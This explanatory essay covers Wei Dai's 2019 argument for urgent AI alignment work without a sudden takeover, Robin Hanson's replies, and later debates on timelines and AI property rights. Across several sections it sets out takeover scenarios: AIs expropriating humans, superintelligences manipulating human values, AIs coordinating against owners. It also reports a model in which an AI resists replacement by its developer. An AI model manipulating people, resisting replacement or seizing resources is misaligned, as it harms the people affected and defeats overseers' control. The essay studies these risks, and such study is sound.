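# Wei Dai's 2019 reasons for working urgently on AI alignment without a sudden AI takeover

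## What Wei Dai argued, and the claim he was answering

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to. Much of it looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. One well-known argument for starting this research early rests on a scenario nicknamed "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which one initially small AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world combined. This might happen with little warning and leave no second chance to get the design right. People who find foom unlikely may then wonder whether there is still reason to hurry.

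Wei Dai thought there were at least four reasons to work urgently on AI alignment even without a sudden AI takeover. He listed them on 15 February 2019 in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post of a few hundred words on the discussion site LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital currency scheme that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. He was answering Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who did early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

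### Hanson's case that foom is what makes AI everyone's problem

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about foom at length on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in exchanges later collected in a book. Yudkowsky was then one of the few people writing about AI risk, and Hanson thought foom was much less likely than he did. In August 2017, Hanson wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry", yet almost nobody was examining how likely foom was.

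Hanson's argument starts from organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter, but they stay under control in most of the ways that matter. Whoever builds one has good reason to keep control of it, since losing control wastes the investment and invites liability and retaliation. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics, so they need to know very little about how an organisation works inside. Victims of a rogue organisation can accuse it and its owners of breaking the law, or deal with it less. Bystanders can punish it for violating a norm, and earn credit with their associates for doing so. Political coalitions can shut it out and turn governments against it. None of this requires anyone to approve the organisation's actions in advance or understand its motives, whereas many AI safety proposals ask for that sort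 of control over AI.

Hanson saw no clear reason why these checks should stop working for AI, so he saw little to gain from acting decades or centuries ahead, when nobody knew what the systems would look like. He granted that the checks sometimes fail, as in wars, revolutions and theft. He also granted that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, despite its wills and contracts. That problem seemed to him very hard to solve and "not obviously worth solving".

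Foom is the exception, because it would produce an AI system that no court, competitor or coalition could restrain, so safety would depend on the system's initial design. As Hanson described it, a small team with few resources finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find several more, while everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, either stealing resources or innovating, and it uses that advantage to take over. Hanson stressed that machines might become far smarter than people, might do so soon, and might make the economy grow much faster than today's, all without foom. Foom also requires one team that began small to outpace everyone else's machines.

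From this he concluded that individual AI projects should manage the risks of their own systems. He thought society at large had cause for concern now only because of foom, or because of an ambition to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one. In his view, anyone who thinks foom improbable and does not share that ambition should place a much lower social value on AI risk work today.

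On 4 August 2017 Hanson added to the post a Twitter poll on why AI risk should be a priority now, with three possible answers: foom, "value drift" (the default future has bad values) and collapse (property rights fail). "Value drift" in the poll refers to where civilisation as a whole ends up, whereas Wei Dai uses it for a change in an AI's own values over time, through further training, self-modification or the building of successors. Even so, Hanson had already listed two reasons similar to ones Wei Dai would later raise against him. In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Hanson explained that by "main reason" he had meant the best argument and was not trying to classify people's motives. Wei Dai replied that this had been unclear because Hanson's post included a poll about motives.

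### Why the draft came out in 2019

Wei Dai drafted his answer in August 2017, the month of Hanson's post, but left it in a folder for a year and a half. He was not sure why, though he may have wanted to add more reasons, details or citations. A new post by Hanson, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), reminded him of the draft. When he published it, he apologised to anyone who had made the same arguments earlier.

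Hanson was discussing *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single mind with goals of its own. These services are a large collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a text, designing a product or monitoring other software. One of the services is developing new services, so automated research can accelerate AI progress, even to the point of an intelligence explosion. The improvement comes from a distributed system of tools and developers, without any single agent having to rewrite itself.

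Hanson saw Drexler's argument as related to his own. He had long held that innovation is rarely "lumpy", so one team seldom gains a huge lead in a single step. Drexler's argument was about the lumpiness of tasks. If separate firms supply many narrow services, he argued, no one service has the scope to take over the world. The critics Hanson quoted doubted that the services would stay separate. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected services to come first, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one, much as systems trained end to end had beaten more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. Peter McCluskey, who was mildly persuaded by Drexler, worried about cases like curing cancer. Having humans check every subtask might delay the cure by hours or by months, and people might be tempted to use a unified agent instead.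 Hanson compared such fears with the old prediction, familiar from Marx and Engels, that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He wrote that most scholars no longer believe this, because firms tend to work better small unless they have a special reason to be big.

Wei Dai does not explain the connection with his draft, but it is clear. In both posts, Hanson argues that the danger comes mainly from concentration, and that ordinary institutions can cope with AI that is not too concentrated. The draft argued that they might fail even then. Drexler did not think a world of AI services was safe either. His report has a chapter on its "ample risks", which include help for bad actors and seductive or addictive applications. The sentence that Wei Dai quotes and answers, which calls foom "the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now", comes from Hanson's 2017 post, not the one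 about Drexler. Wei Dai introduces it with "recently", which was true when he wrote the draft.

### The four reasons

Most of Wei Dai's reasons concern value alignment, which means making an AI pursue what humans value, not just making it controllable. The list below keeps the original order and stays close to the original wording.

1. Property rights are "likely to not hold up" when AIs are far more capable than humans. The intelligence explosion may well be global, with very fast AI-driven growth spread over many systems and owners and no single system taking over by itself. That would not make alignment work much less urgent.

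2. Aligned values, together with strong controls against value drift, are an extra constraint on the design of an AI. The constraint will probably be very costly "at both design and run time". If the first human-level AIs that people deploy lack aligned values, aligned AIs will have great difficulty catching up and becoming competitive.

3. AIs' control of the economy will grow over time. The growth may be slow on the AIs' own time scale and quick on the human one. It could leave people little time to solve value alignment before human values have only "a very small share of the universe", even if property rights hold.

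4. By the time human-level AIs exist and the difficulty of value alignment is really obvious, superintelligent AIs may not be far behind. They can probably find ways to bend people's beliefs and values to their own benefit, for instance through highly effective propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Without an equally capable, value-aligned AI to protect him, Wei Dai writes, "I don't know how I would secure my mind", even if his property rights were technically secure.

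Wei Dai's list is a series of fallbacks, each conceding a little more to Hanson. The argument about property rights doesn't assume foom, only a wide gap in ability between AIs and people. It challenges the check that Hanson put first, since law protects an owner only while somebody can enforce it. The argument about the economy applies even if the law holds and nobody steals anything, because human owners can still end up with a tiny fraction of a much larger total. The argument about manipulation also assumes secure property, but it concerns the owner's judgement, which property law does not protect. A person whose beliefs an AI has reshaped could sign everything away in transactions that are legal and, on their face, voluntary.

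Wei Dai uses the argument about cost to answer an easy reply to the other three, rather than to describe another disaster. The reply is that people could start with whatever AI works and put in better values afterwards. Hanson gave similar advice in 2017, which was to "mostly wait and deal with any such problems later".

Wei Dai implies throughout the list that the wrong values could gain lasting control, but never names this risk. If aligned AIs cannot catch up and human values keep only a tiny share of the universe, a bad start may be permanent. Wei Dai mentions philosophy only as a means of manipulation and leaves out the risk of philosophical error. This omission is a little surprising, because Wei Dai had posted an argument about philosophical difficulty only five days earlier.

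### How sudden, and how soon

Wei Dai's list gives reasons for urgency even if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor concentrated, though it is easy to misread as an argument about when AGI will come. Estimates of how many years remain until AGI, called "timelines", are a separate matter from how sudden or concentrated its arrival is. Someone may expect AGI within ten years with no single winner, or in a hundred years followed by a takeover within a week.

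Wei Dai's four reasons do not assume a sudden local takeover, in which a single AI system leaves all the others behind, and they give no date for AGI. They also do not assume that everything will go slowly. The economic argument depends on growth that is quick by human standards, and the argument about manipulation depends on superintelligence following soon after human-level AI.

In comments under the post, Wei Dai also argued that alignment work is urgent even if AGI is a century or more away, because hard philosophical problems may take a long time to solve. Hanson argued in the same comments that most of the effort should wait, and he still held that view that September, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

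### What "disjunctive" means here

A disjunctive argument has several separate reasons for one conclusion, any one of which would be enough. A critic has to refute all of them, whereas refuting a single step is enough when each step of an argument depends on the one before.

Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Wei Dai gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that each of the four reasons has a 20% chance of being right, and that they are independent, so that the truth about one carries no information about the others. Each reason then fails with probability 0.8, and all four fail with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance that at least one holds is

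1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. A critic who completely refutes one of the four brings the figure down only to 1 − 0.8^3, about 49%. But if the four stand or fall together, there is in effect one reason in four wordings, and the figure stays at 20%.

The reasons are not independent, because they all depend on the assumption that AIs will not be aligned without a deliberate and possibly expensive effort. If ordinary commercial development instead produced AIs that cared about what humans value, an economy they controlled would serve human values. They would have no motive to corrupt anyone's beliefs, and aligned AIs developed later would not need to catch up with them. Even if property rights failed, people might suffer little harm.

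The same calculation can include a premise that all four reasons share. Suppose the premise has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is true, each reason independently has a 40% chance of holding. Each reason still has a 20% chance of being right (0.5 × 0.4), but the chance that at least one holds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^4), or about 44%. Adding more reasons that depend on the premise can never raise that chance above 50%. Doubt about the premise therefore weakens the whole list, whereas refuting one reason does not weaken the others.

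Hanson did not dispute this premise. His case relies on outside checks that are supposed to work whatever an AI's motives are. The premise came up only in passing, when a commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* quoted an Isaac Asimov story in which machines quietly steer humanity towards its own good. Wei Dai, guessing at what the commenter meant, found it "somewhat plausible" that AIs might be more moral than humans without special effort, but did not think it "a reasonable mainline expectation". He gave no further argument, which is thin support for a premise that all four of his reasons need.

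In March 2019 Wei Dai took the same approach much further in *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of 26 items that he wrote in a couple of hours. Daniel Kokotajlo joined as coauthor in 2020. The list again includes loss of property rights, gradual loss of influence and the corruption of human values, and it adds the philosophical errors that the February post had left out. Wei Dai meant it partly to "re-emphasize the disjunctive nature of AI risk", but he conceded that some items are subcategories or causes of others.

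## Whether alignment work could wait for warning signs

In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Hanson argued about timing rather than answering the four reasons one by one. Even if AI will one day pose problems worth working on, he wrote, people will know much more about them later, and resources saved now can grow in the meantime. He thought that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they spend. Some problems have "intrinsic clocks", but alignment did not look to him like one of them. Society could therefore wait for a warning sign, an observable event showing that a problem is near enough to justify spending heavily on it. He made an exception for foom, because it would give few visible signs beforehand.

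He did want a few people to track the problem and alert everyone else, but he distrusted calls for more than that, since researchers in most fields say their own field deserves more money. Wei Dai answered that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did not think foom highly likely, was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. Wei Dai himself had earned only some informal prizes from the subject.

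Hanson gave a fuller version in September 2019, when he told AI Impacts that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but that an argument about how bad an outcome would be was not yet an argument for starting early. His example was a post by Christiano, which he read as a warning that clever agents are especially hard to control. Hanson disputed the claim (Christiano replied that he had not made it) and added that even if it were true, it gave no reason to begin far in advance. Hanson's distinction also applies to Wei Dai's list. The failure of property rights is a bad outcome, but that reason doesn't specify when it would happen. The reasons about a fast-growing AI economy and quickly arriving superintelligence do concern timing, because they imply little time between seeing the problem and losing the chance to fix it.

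Hanson also rejected building a research field now for later use. He compared this to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He agreed that a field takes time to build, but thought this matters only if the field will be needed in about that much time. He thought AGI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several.

Hanson was confident there would be warning because he thought innovation rarely comes in big jumps. If the average estimate for AGI is 200 years and it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, which he agreed might be high enough to act on. If it depends on a great many small advances, the date may vary by only about 10% either way, so AGI would not arrive next year. He cited the record of the best locomotives since about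 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He also worried that early alarms would lead the public to ignore later ones.

### What more money could buy later

Several commenters doubted that a late surge of money would buy as much progress as earlier spending. One compared alignment with inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. Another observed that some sciences had received a thousand times more resources without moving a thousand times faster. Hanson's plan could still work if the only cause was that the easy discoveries had already been made. It would work less well if progress depends on a few exceptional people, or if large numbers of researchers cannot keep track of each other's best work. Specialised fields also need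 years of training before a newcomer can begin, and Hanson thought alignment had no fixed delay of this sort.

A commenter with software in mind guessed that

output = time × log(number of programmers).

Suppose a project needs 30 units of output, and a team's yearly output is the base-10 logarithm of its number of programmers. Ten programmers produce 1 unit a year and finish in 30 years. A thousand produce 3 units a year and finish in 10 years, and finishing in five would take a million. A funder who waits 20 years and then hires a thousand programmers finishes at the same time as one who hires ten at the start, but pays for 10,000 years of work instead of 300.

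The formula is a guess about people dividing up one project. The discussion included an exception that favours Hanson, which is that separate small teams may each be trying for the same breakthrough, as with public-key encryption, rather than sharing one project, as with the moon landing. If each team independently has a 1% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten teams and about 63% with a hundred. Money spent late would work well on a problem like that if there were enough capable teams to hire.

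Wei Dai doubted that holding off on alignment work now would leave more resources for it later. Researchers who stay away from alignment today do not cause more alignment researchers to exist later. A funder can save money, but people in the field already complained more about a shortage of talent than of funding. When the signs become clear, plenty of other money will arrive, and the saved sum will add little. Hanson replied that there was nothing to debate unless people could move some resource, whatever they called it. Wei Dai agreed that donors and researchers could switch to another cause, and asked which one Hanson thought was better. Wei Dai's argument is a good objection to saving for alignment in particular, but it does not show that alignment is the best use of the money today.

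Another comment recommended spending today's money on the foom case if foom and a slower arrival are equally likely and the slower one would bring ten times as much funding once evidence accumulates. The reasoning was that more reluctant funders would take care of the slower case. This supports early work, but it agrees with Hanson in making foom the reason for urgency.

### Whether the warning would come in time

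Wei Dai thought the right time to start depended on how hard the problems are, which sign would leave enough time, and how much tools and understanding would improve without deliberate effort. Someone could reasonably judge that the signs had already appeared. One commenter, describing the case against foom, expected people in the industry to have the time and skill to notice problems and start working on them. Another asked how that differed from what was already happening at DeepMind and OpenAI. The same commenter suggested that AI might push humans aside over several years, with economic incentives too strong to stop it and too little time to solve alignment from scratch. Hanson told Wei Dai that AGI "isn't remotely close" and that he did not believe people who thought they saw signs of it.

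A warning sign dramatic enough to change behaviour might also come very late. In another discussion, a commenter used the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, with its frightening injuries and cost of around $100 billion, as the standard for such a sign. The commenter expected that by the time an AI system could cause that much fear, developers would be on the verge of building systems nobody could control. Self-driving cars are evidence against this view, since their developers seem to be very careful about risks that everybody can picture.

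Hanson kept to his position. In 2022 he wrote that the possibility of AI within a few decades did not by itself justify early work, which also had to be more useful than investing the money. In 2023, after the new chatbots had impressed the public, he wrote that past trends suggested the next great economic transition would take roughly a decade. He considered that plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to expose alignment problems. He also noted that the chatbots were very unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. A critic replied that Hanson had projected the decade from only three earlier transitions, to humans, farming and industry. Three data points leave very wide error bars, and an error of a few years would matter a great deal.

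### Problems that might take a century

Wei Dai argued for starting early even if AGI is a century away, because the safest approaches to alignment seem to need answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take that long to find. He thought it would be "pretty hopeless" to start only at "a clear 10-year warning".

Dai set out his reasoning in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He wrote that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions, such as what is valuable and on what scale. He knew of five ways this might turn out well.

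1. People solve the important problems in advance and build the answers into AI.
2. People solve "metaphilosophy", which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI but before space colonisation, and humanity reflects for thousands or millions of years.
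5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually, with no disaster in the meantime.

Wei Dai thought something would probably go wrong on every route. The fifth route looks easiest, but he had argued in an earlier post that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt its users' values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and human values may fail in the same way. An AI that sincerely tries to find what somebody wants most could end up searching for weak points in that person's judgement, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. One commenter thought the comparison too strong, because human reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which it evolved.

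Hanson doubted that solving philosophical problems would help much. He thought people could do plenty of useful work on concrete variations once they could see the actual form of the systems. Wei Dai asked why philosophical work could not complement that. The disagreement is partly about what alignment requires. Engineers can test whether a particular system obeys instructions, but they cannot learn which instructions are worth giving by testing the system.

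The weak part of Wei Dai's argument is his estimate that the philosophical work was "fairly likely" to take at least a century. He did not derive the figure, and he allowed a significant chance that humanity would get lucky. If the work takes a hundred years and AGI is thirty years away, even starting immediately would not finish it in time. The estimate is therefore a reason to slow AI down, and Wei Dai did come to prefer a long pause in AI development, combined with enhancing human intelligence.

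### Whether AIs could do the philosophy

Even if the philosophy is hard, AI may help with it, which is a reason to wait. A commenter under Wei Dai's 2019 post argued that a corrigible AI and its overseers could work on metaphilosophy together, and should find it easier than humans alone do now. Wei Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI built before people had made much progress on it might not help much, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. Companies would also spend more on technical ability because customers want it. And values that AI had already corrupted might never recover.

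In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog gave odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs failed to find them, Bentham's Bulldog thought they would probably get closer than humans. Two reasons for optimism are that philosophy rarely has to wait for experiments and that evolution produced human philosophers without selecting for philosophy. Wei Dai has also found it plausible, for the first reason, that AI could speed up philosophy more than science.

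The difficulty is checking AIs' answers to philosophical questions. One proposal in the essay is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best AIs to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people and AIs can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought doubted that this repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that developers train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that good reasoning about checkable questions might not carry over, especially if ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions.

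Some recent evidence makes that worry more concrete. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports much faster progress on software engineering that is easy to check and needs little original thought. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Philosophy is about as open-ended as tasks get, so this gap suggests that strong results in mathematics or programming are poor evidence that AIs have become good at philosophy, though it does not show that they will stay bad at it.

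Wei Dai later described a further obstacle in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*. Nobody has settled what values are or whether morality is objective, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about both, and so also about whether serving humans is right. Training that rewards confident loyalty might therefore suppress good philosophical reasoning or teach the AI to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested having some systems do philosophical research and others only follow instructions. That might avoid the conflict, though somebody would still have to judge the research.

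Another way around the problem is to give the first powerful AI a more limited task. A comment under *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, a short post by Wei Dai, mentions an AI that only enforces a ban on further AI development. Its makers could presumably build it without solving ethics. If they could control it, it would give people more time to work on the philosophy.

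### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson asked Wei Dai for a good argument that AGI was coming soon enough to justify a lot of effort. Wei Dai knew of no good argument that it would arrive in the next few decades, and said that most people relied on intuition or surveys. He quoted an interview in which Christiano gave about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20, while stressing how uncertain he was. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that extending this trend put AGI a long way off. Wei Dai did not defend the numbers, since his own reasons did not depend on them, but asked what probability would make substantial work worthwhile.

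Nobody accepted the bet in that discussion. Wei Dai quoted the interview in February 2019, so the ten-year window ends by February 2029 and the twenty-year window by February 2039. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 15% was a sensible estimate.

Hanson's record on other bets is mixed. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) staked $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and on 1 January 2025 he noted that he had won. He did worse with a bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning that bet, on a page showing Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. They gave him a 3% chance of winning the bet in the title, which is about whether emulations of human brains will arrive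 before AGI built from scratch.

A more recent wager resembles the one he offered in 2019. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side stakes $240,000 that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. The other side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, stakes $60,000 that it will, and breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, since 60 / (60 + 240) = 0.2. Explosive growth and the end of human labour are different events, but MacAskill's side has accepted odds close to the ones Hanson found absurd.

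AI has improved much faster than Hanson expected. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The Redwood Research post put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%.

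Other forecasts are slower. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI revenue is soaring but AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. A median near 2050 is compatible with a 35% chance by 2039, though the survey left out mainly physical occupations, and human labour as a whole would take longer to become obsolete. Christiano's ten-year figure may well turn out to be wrong, but his numbers no longer look extreme, while "at least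 a century" does.

Hanson suggested tracking the automation of US jobs as a proxy for AI progress, but jobs have changed less than AI's abilities. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites a Stanford study that found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI, which is a real effect but far from obsolescence. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If the gap is long, employment figures will look reassuring for years after capable systems exist, and somebody who waited for those figures to change before working on alignment could start very late.

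### Whether effort followed the signs

Hanson's plan also depends on people responding to warning signs and working on the right problems. Growth in total safety spending would not be enough to show that they were working on the right problems, because new money may go to whatever is easiest to see. Wei Dai made this objection in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can understand some problems, which he calls legible, and are unlikely to allow an AI's release while those problems look unsolved. Other problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may allow a release without noticing them. He concluded that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value, because solving them brings AGI closer while the hidden problems remain.

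That conclusion goes too far if solving a legible problem also prevents a disaster that leaders would otherwise have risked. But the distinction between legible and illegible problems still exposes a gap in Hanson's case, because a problem that gives no recognisable sign will not attract the late surge of resources he counted on. Philosophical competence in AI is a fair test case. In 2019, a commenter who was fairly optimistic about the problem agreed that almost nobody was working on it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Wei Dai still judged it largely illegible "and hence neglected". It has received some attention since then. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 interview with him, discusses whether AIs' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

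Wei Dai also thinks that the value of extra time depends on how many problems need solving. In an exchange with MacAskill, he compared the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. Here f can be read as the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years. It rises from 50% with no pause to 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If four such problems are independent and all need solving, the chance of success is f^4, which rises from about 6% to 32% and then 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a short delay can leave most of the risk in place.

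In his 2023 restatement, Hanson objected to such delays mainly because he feared that regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios would stop progress rather than postpone it, as he believed had happened with nuclear power for seventy years. That is a reason to be wary of a pause, but not a reason against paying more people to work on alignment while AI development continues.

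## Property rights and the human share of the economy

Wei Dai's first reason, that property rights will probably fail once AIs are far more capable than people, contradicts a view Hanson had held for years. In 2009 Hanson argued that people deciding what sort of robots they want should care more about law than about values. He compared the decision to choosing a country to live in. People of working age look for a country where their skills are valued and there is little violence or theft, and care much less about the inhabitants' answers to surveys about values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he argued, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought that if robots settled disputes among themselves with the same law that they applied to humans, people could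 live comfortably on their savings, though without playing a central role.

Hanson said little about why the robots would follow a shared law. Guive Assadi offers a reason in *The case for AI property rights*, which cites Hanson's post *Prefer Law to Values* as related work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs. He proposes letting AIs with lasting, consistent goals earn wages, own assets and make contracts.

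### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Suppose a coalition of AIs could easily take everything humans own. If it did, every AI would learn that a strong enough coalition may rob weaker owners, and would have to wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that nobody robbed would lose, because others would work and invest less if they could not count on keeping the proceeds. Assadi calls secure property a focal point in a coordination game, meaning the rule everyone expects others to follow when each party does best by following the same rule as the rest. This argument applies even if AIs neither like humans nor want their labour. An AI that cared only about paperclips might get more of them by working, investing its wages and buying them than by joining a risky revolt.

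Assadi discusses three situations in which AIs might settle on a different rule. In the first, a single AI outgrows everybody else, as in foom, so it has no other agents to reassure. He puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at 5–10%. In the second, a group of AIs coordinates so well that it can rob humans and reliably stop there. Assadi expects secrets and unenforceable promises to keep hampering coordination between AIs. Even a "treaty bot", an AI that two sides build together to enforce a deal, might contain a back door that one side had hidden. In the third, AIs treat "AIs only" as the natural boundary for property rights. He thinks that denying AIs rights makes this more likely because it gives them a common grievance.

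In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan challenged Assadi on this, suggesting that AIs could cut out owners who produce nothing and leave productive ones alone. Assadi answered that today's productive AI will be obsolete one day and will want to keep its savings. His argument requires that AI progress continue and that older AIs be unable to upgrade indefinitely. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade too if AIs can. Filan thought upgrades would be much easier for AIs, because engineers can record their training data and inspect their internal workings.

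The reply about obsolescence works against a rule that takes property from the useless, but it is much weaker against a rule that takes property from humans, because an ageing AI would never be subject to that rule. Assadi's protection against it is a society in which humans and AIs already belong to the same firms and alliances. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* similarly recommended living intermingled with robots and using the same institutions for everyone.

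### Alaska, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would win if Alaskans fought back. He thinks they don't mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He points to Soviet Russia after 1917. The Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, and industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%.

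Both examples concern people who work. Filan said he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, which is why he can imagine being robbed next. The Bolsheviks took property from people producing food and goods during a civil war. Although the collapse is good evidence about what happens when producers are robbed, it is weak evidence about robbing idle owners.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which needs far less land than hunting, and then give up most of the land they no longer needed. The Cherokee adopted it, along with a government modelled on the American one. Settlers still invaded their land, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and removed them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars costlier, but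 the United States did it anyway. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would have taken perhaps 90% of the land in a half-coerced sale, so owners could lose nearly everything without total expropriation.

Filan also worried that if one AI seized some human property, others would become more likely to do the same. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of seizing property unprompted, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers.

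Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the people who did it. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a colonial war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi stresses that the gap in capability was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. He accepts that the gap between AIs and humans may become that large, but expects that by then they will have shared a legal system for a long time.

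Wei Dai's claim is about that situation, and none of the three cases tests it. Alaskans share a legal system with other Americans and are just as capable. The Cherokee had treaties and faced a moderate gap, and they lost. The Tasmanians had neither legal protection nor strength. Assadi's other examples of restraint do not help much either, because the conquered people in them kept something by being useful, and humans in Assadi's future may not be useful. The Spanish let the Aztec royal family become nobles because that made Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols gave up a plan to turn China into pasture when an adviser pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead.

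### Whether peace depends on trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, recommends similar rights, but its argument depends on humans having something to sell. Under current law, companies own the AI systems they make. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side has reason to attack first.

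They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. A single grand peace treaty would not help, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But AIs that can make contracts, own property and sue for damages can trade with humans in many small deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure. If the expected gains raise the value of peace to 10, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

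If human work became worthless to AIs, the AIs' payoff from peace would fall back to 3 and the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein answer that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better at everything may hire humans for lesser tasks, since its own time is worth more elsewhere. Assadi's version does not need human work to stay valuable, because his humans can live entirely on rents and dividends, but it has to rely on AIs fearing one another instead.

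### The dispute over owning galaxies

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) argues against the idea that shares in an AI company might one day buy moons or galaxies. Lermen argues that property always depends on somebody's power to enforce it, and that an AI more powerful than any state would have no reason to honour entries in a government database. Many such AIs might agree to respect one another's property and still ignore that of humans, who would not be part of the agreement. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky making the same point by comparing such a property claim to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

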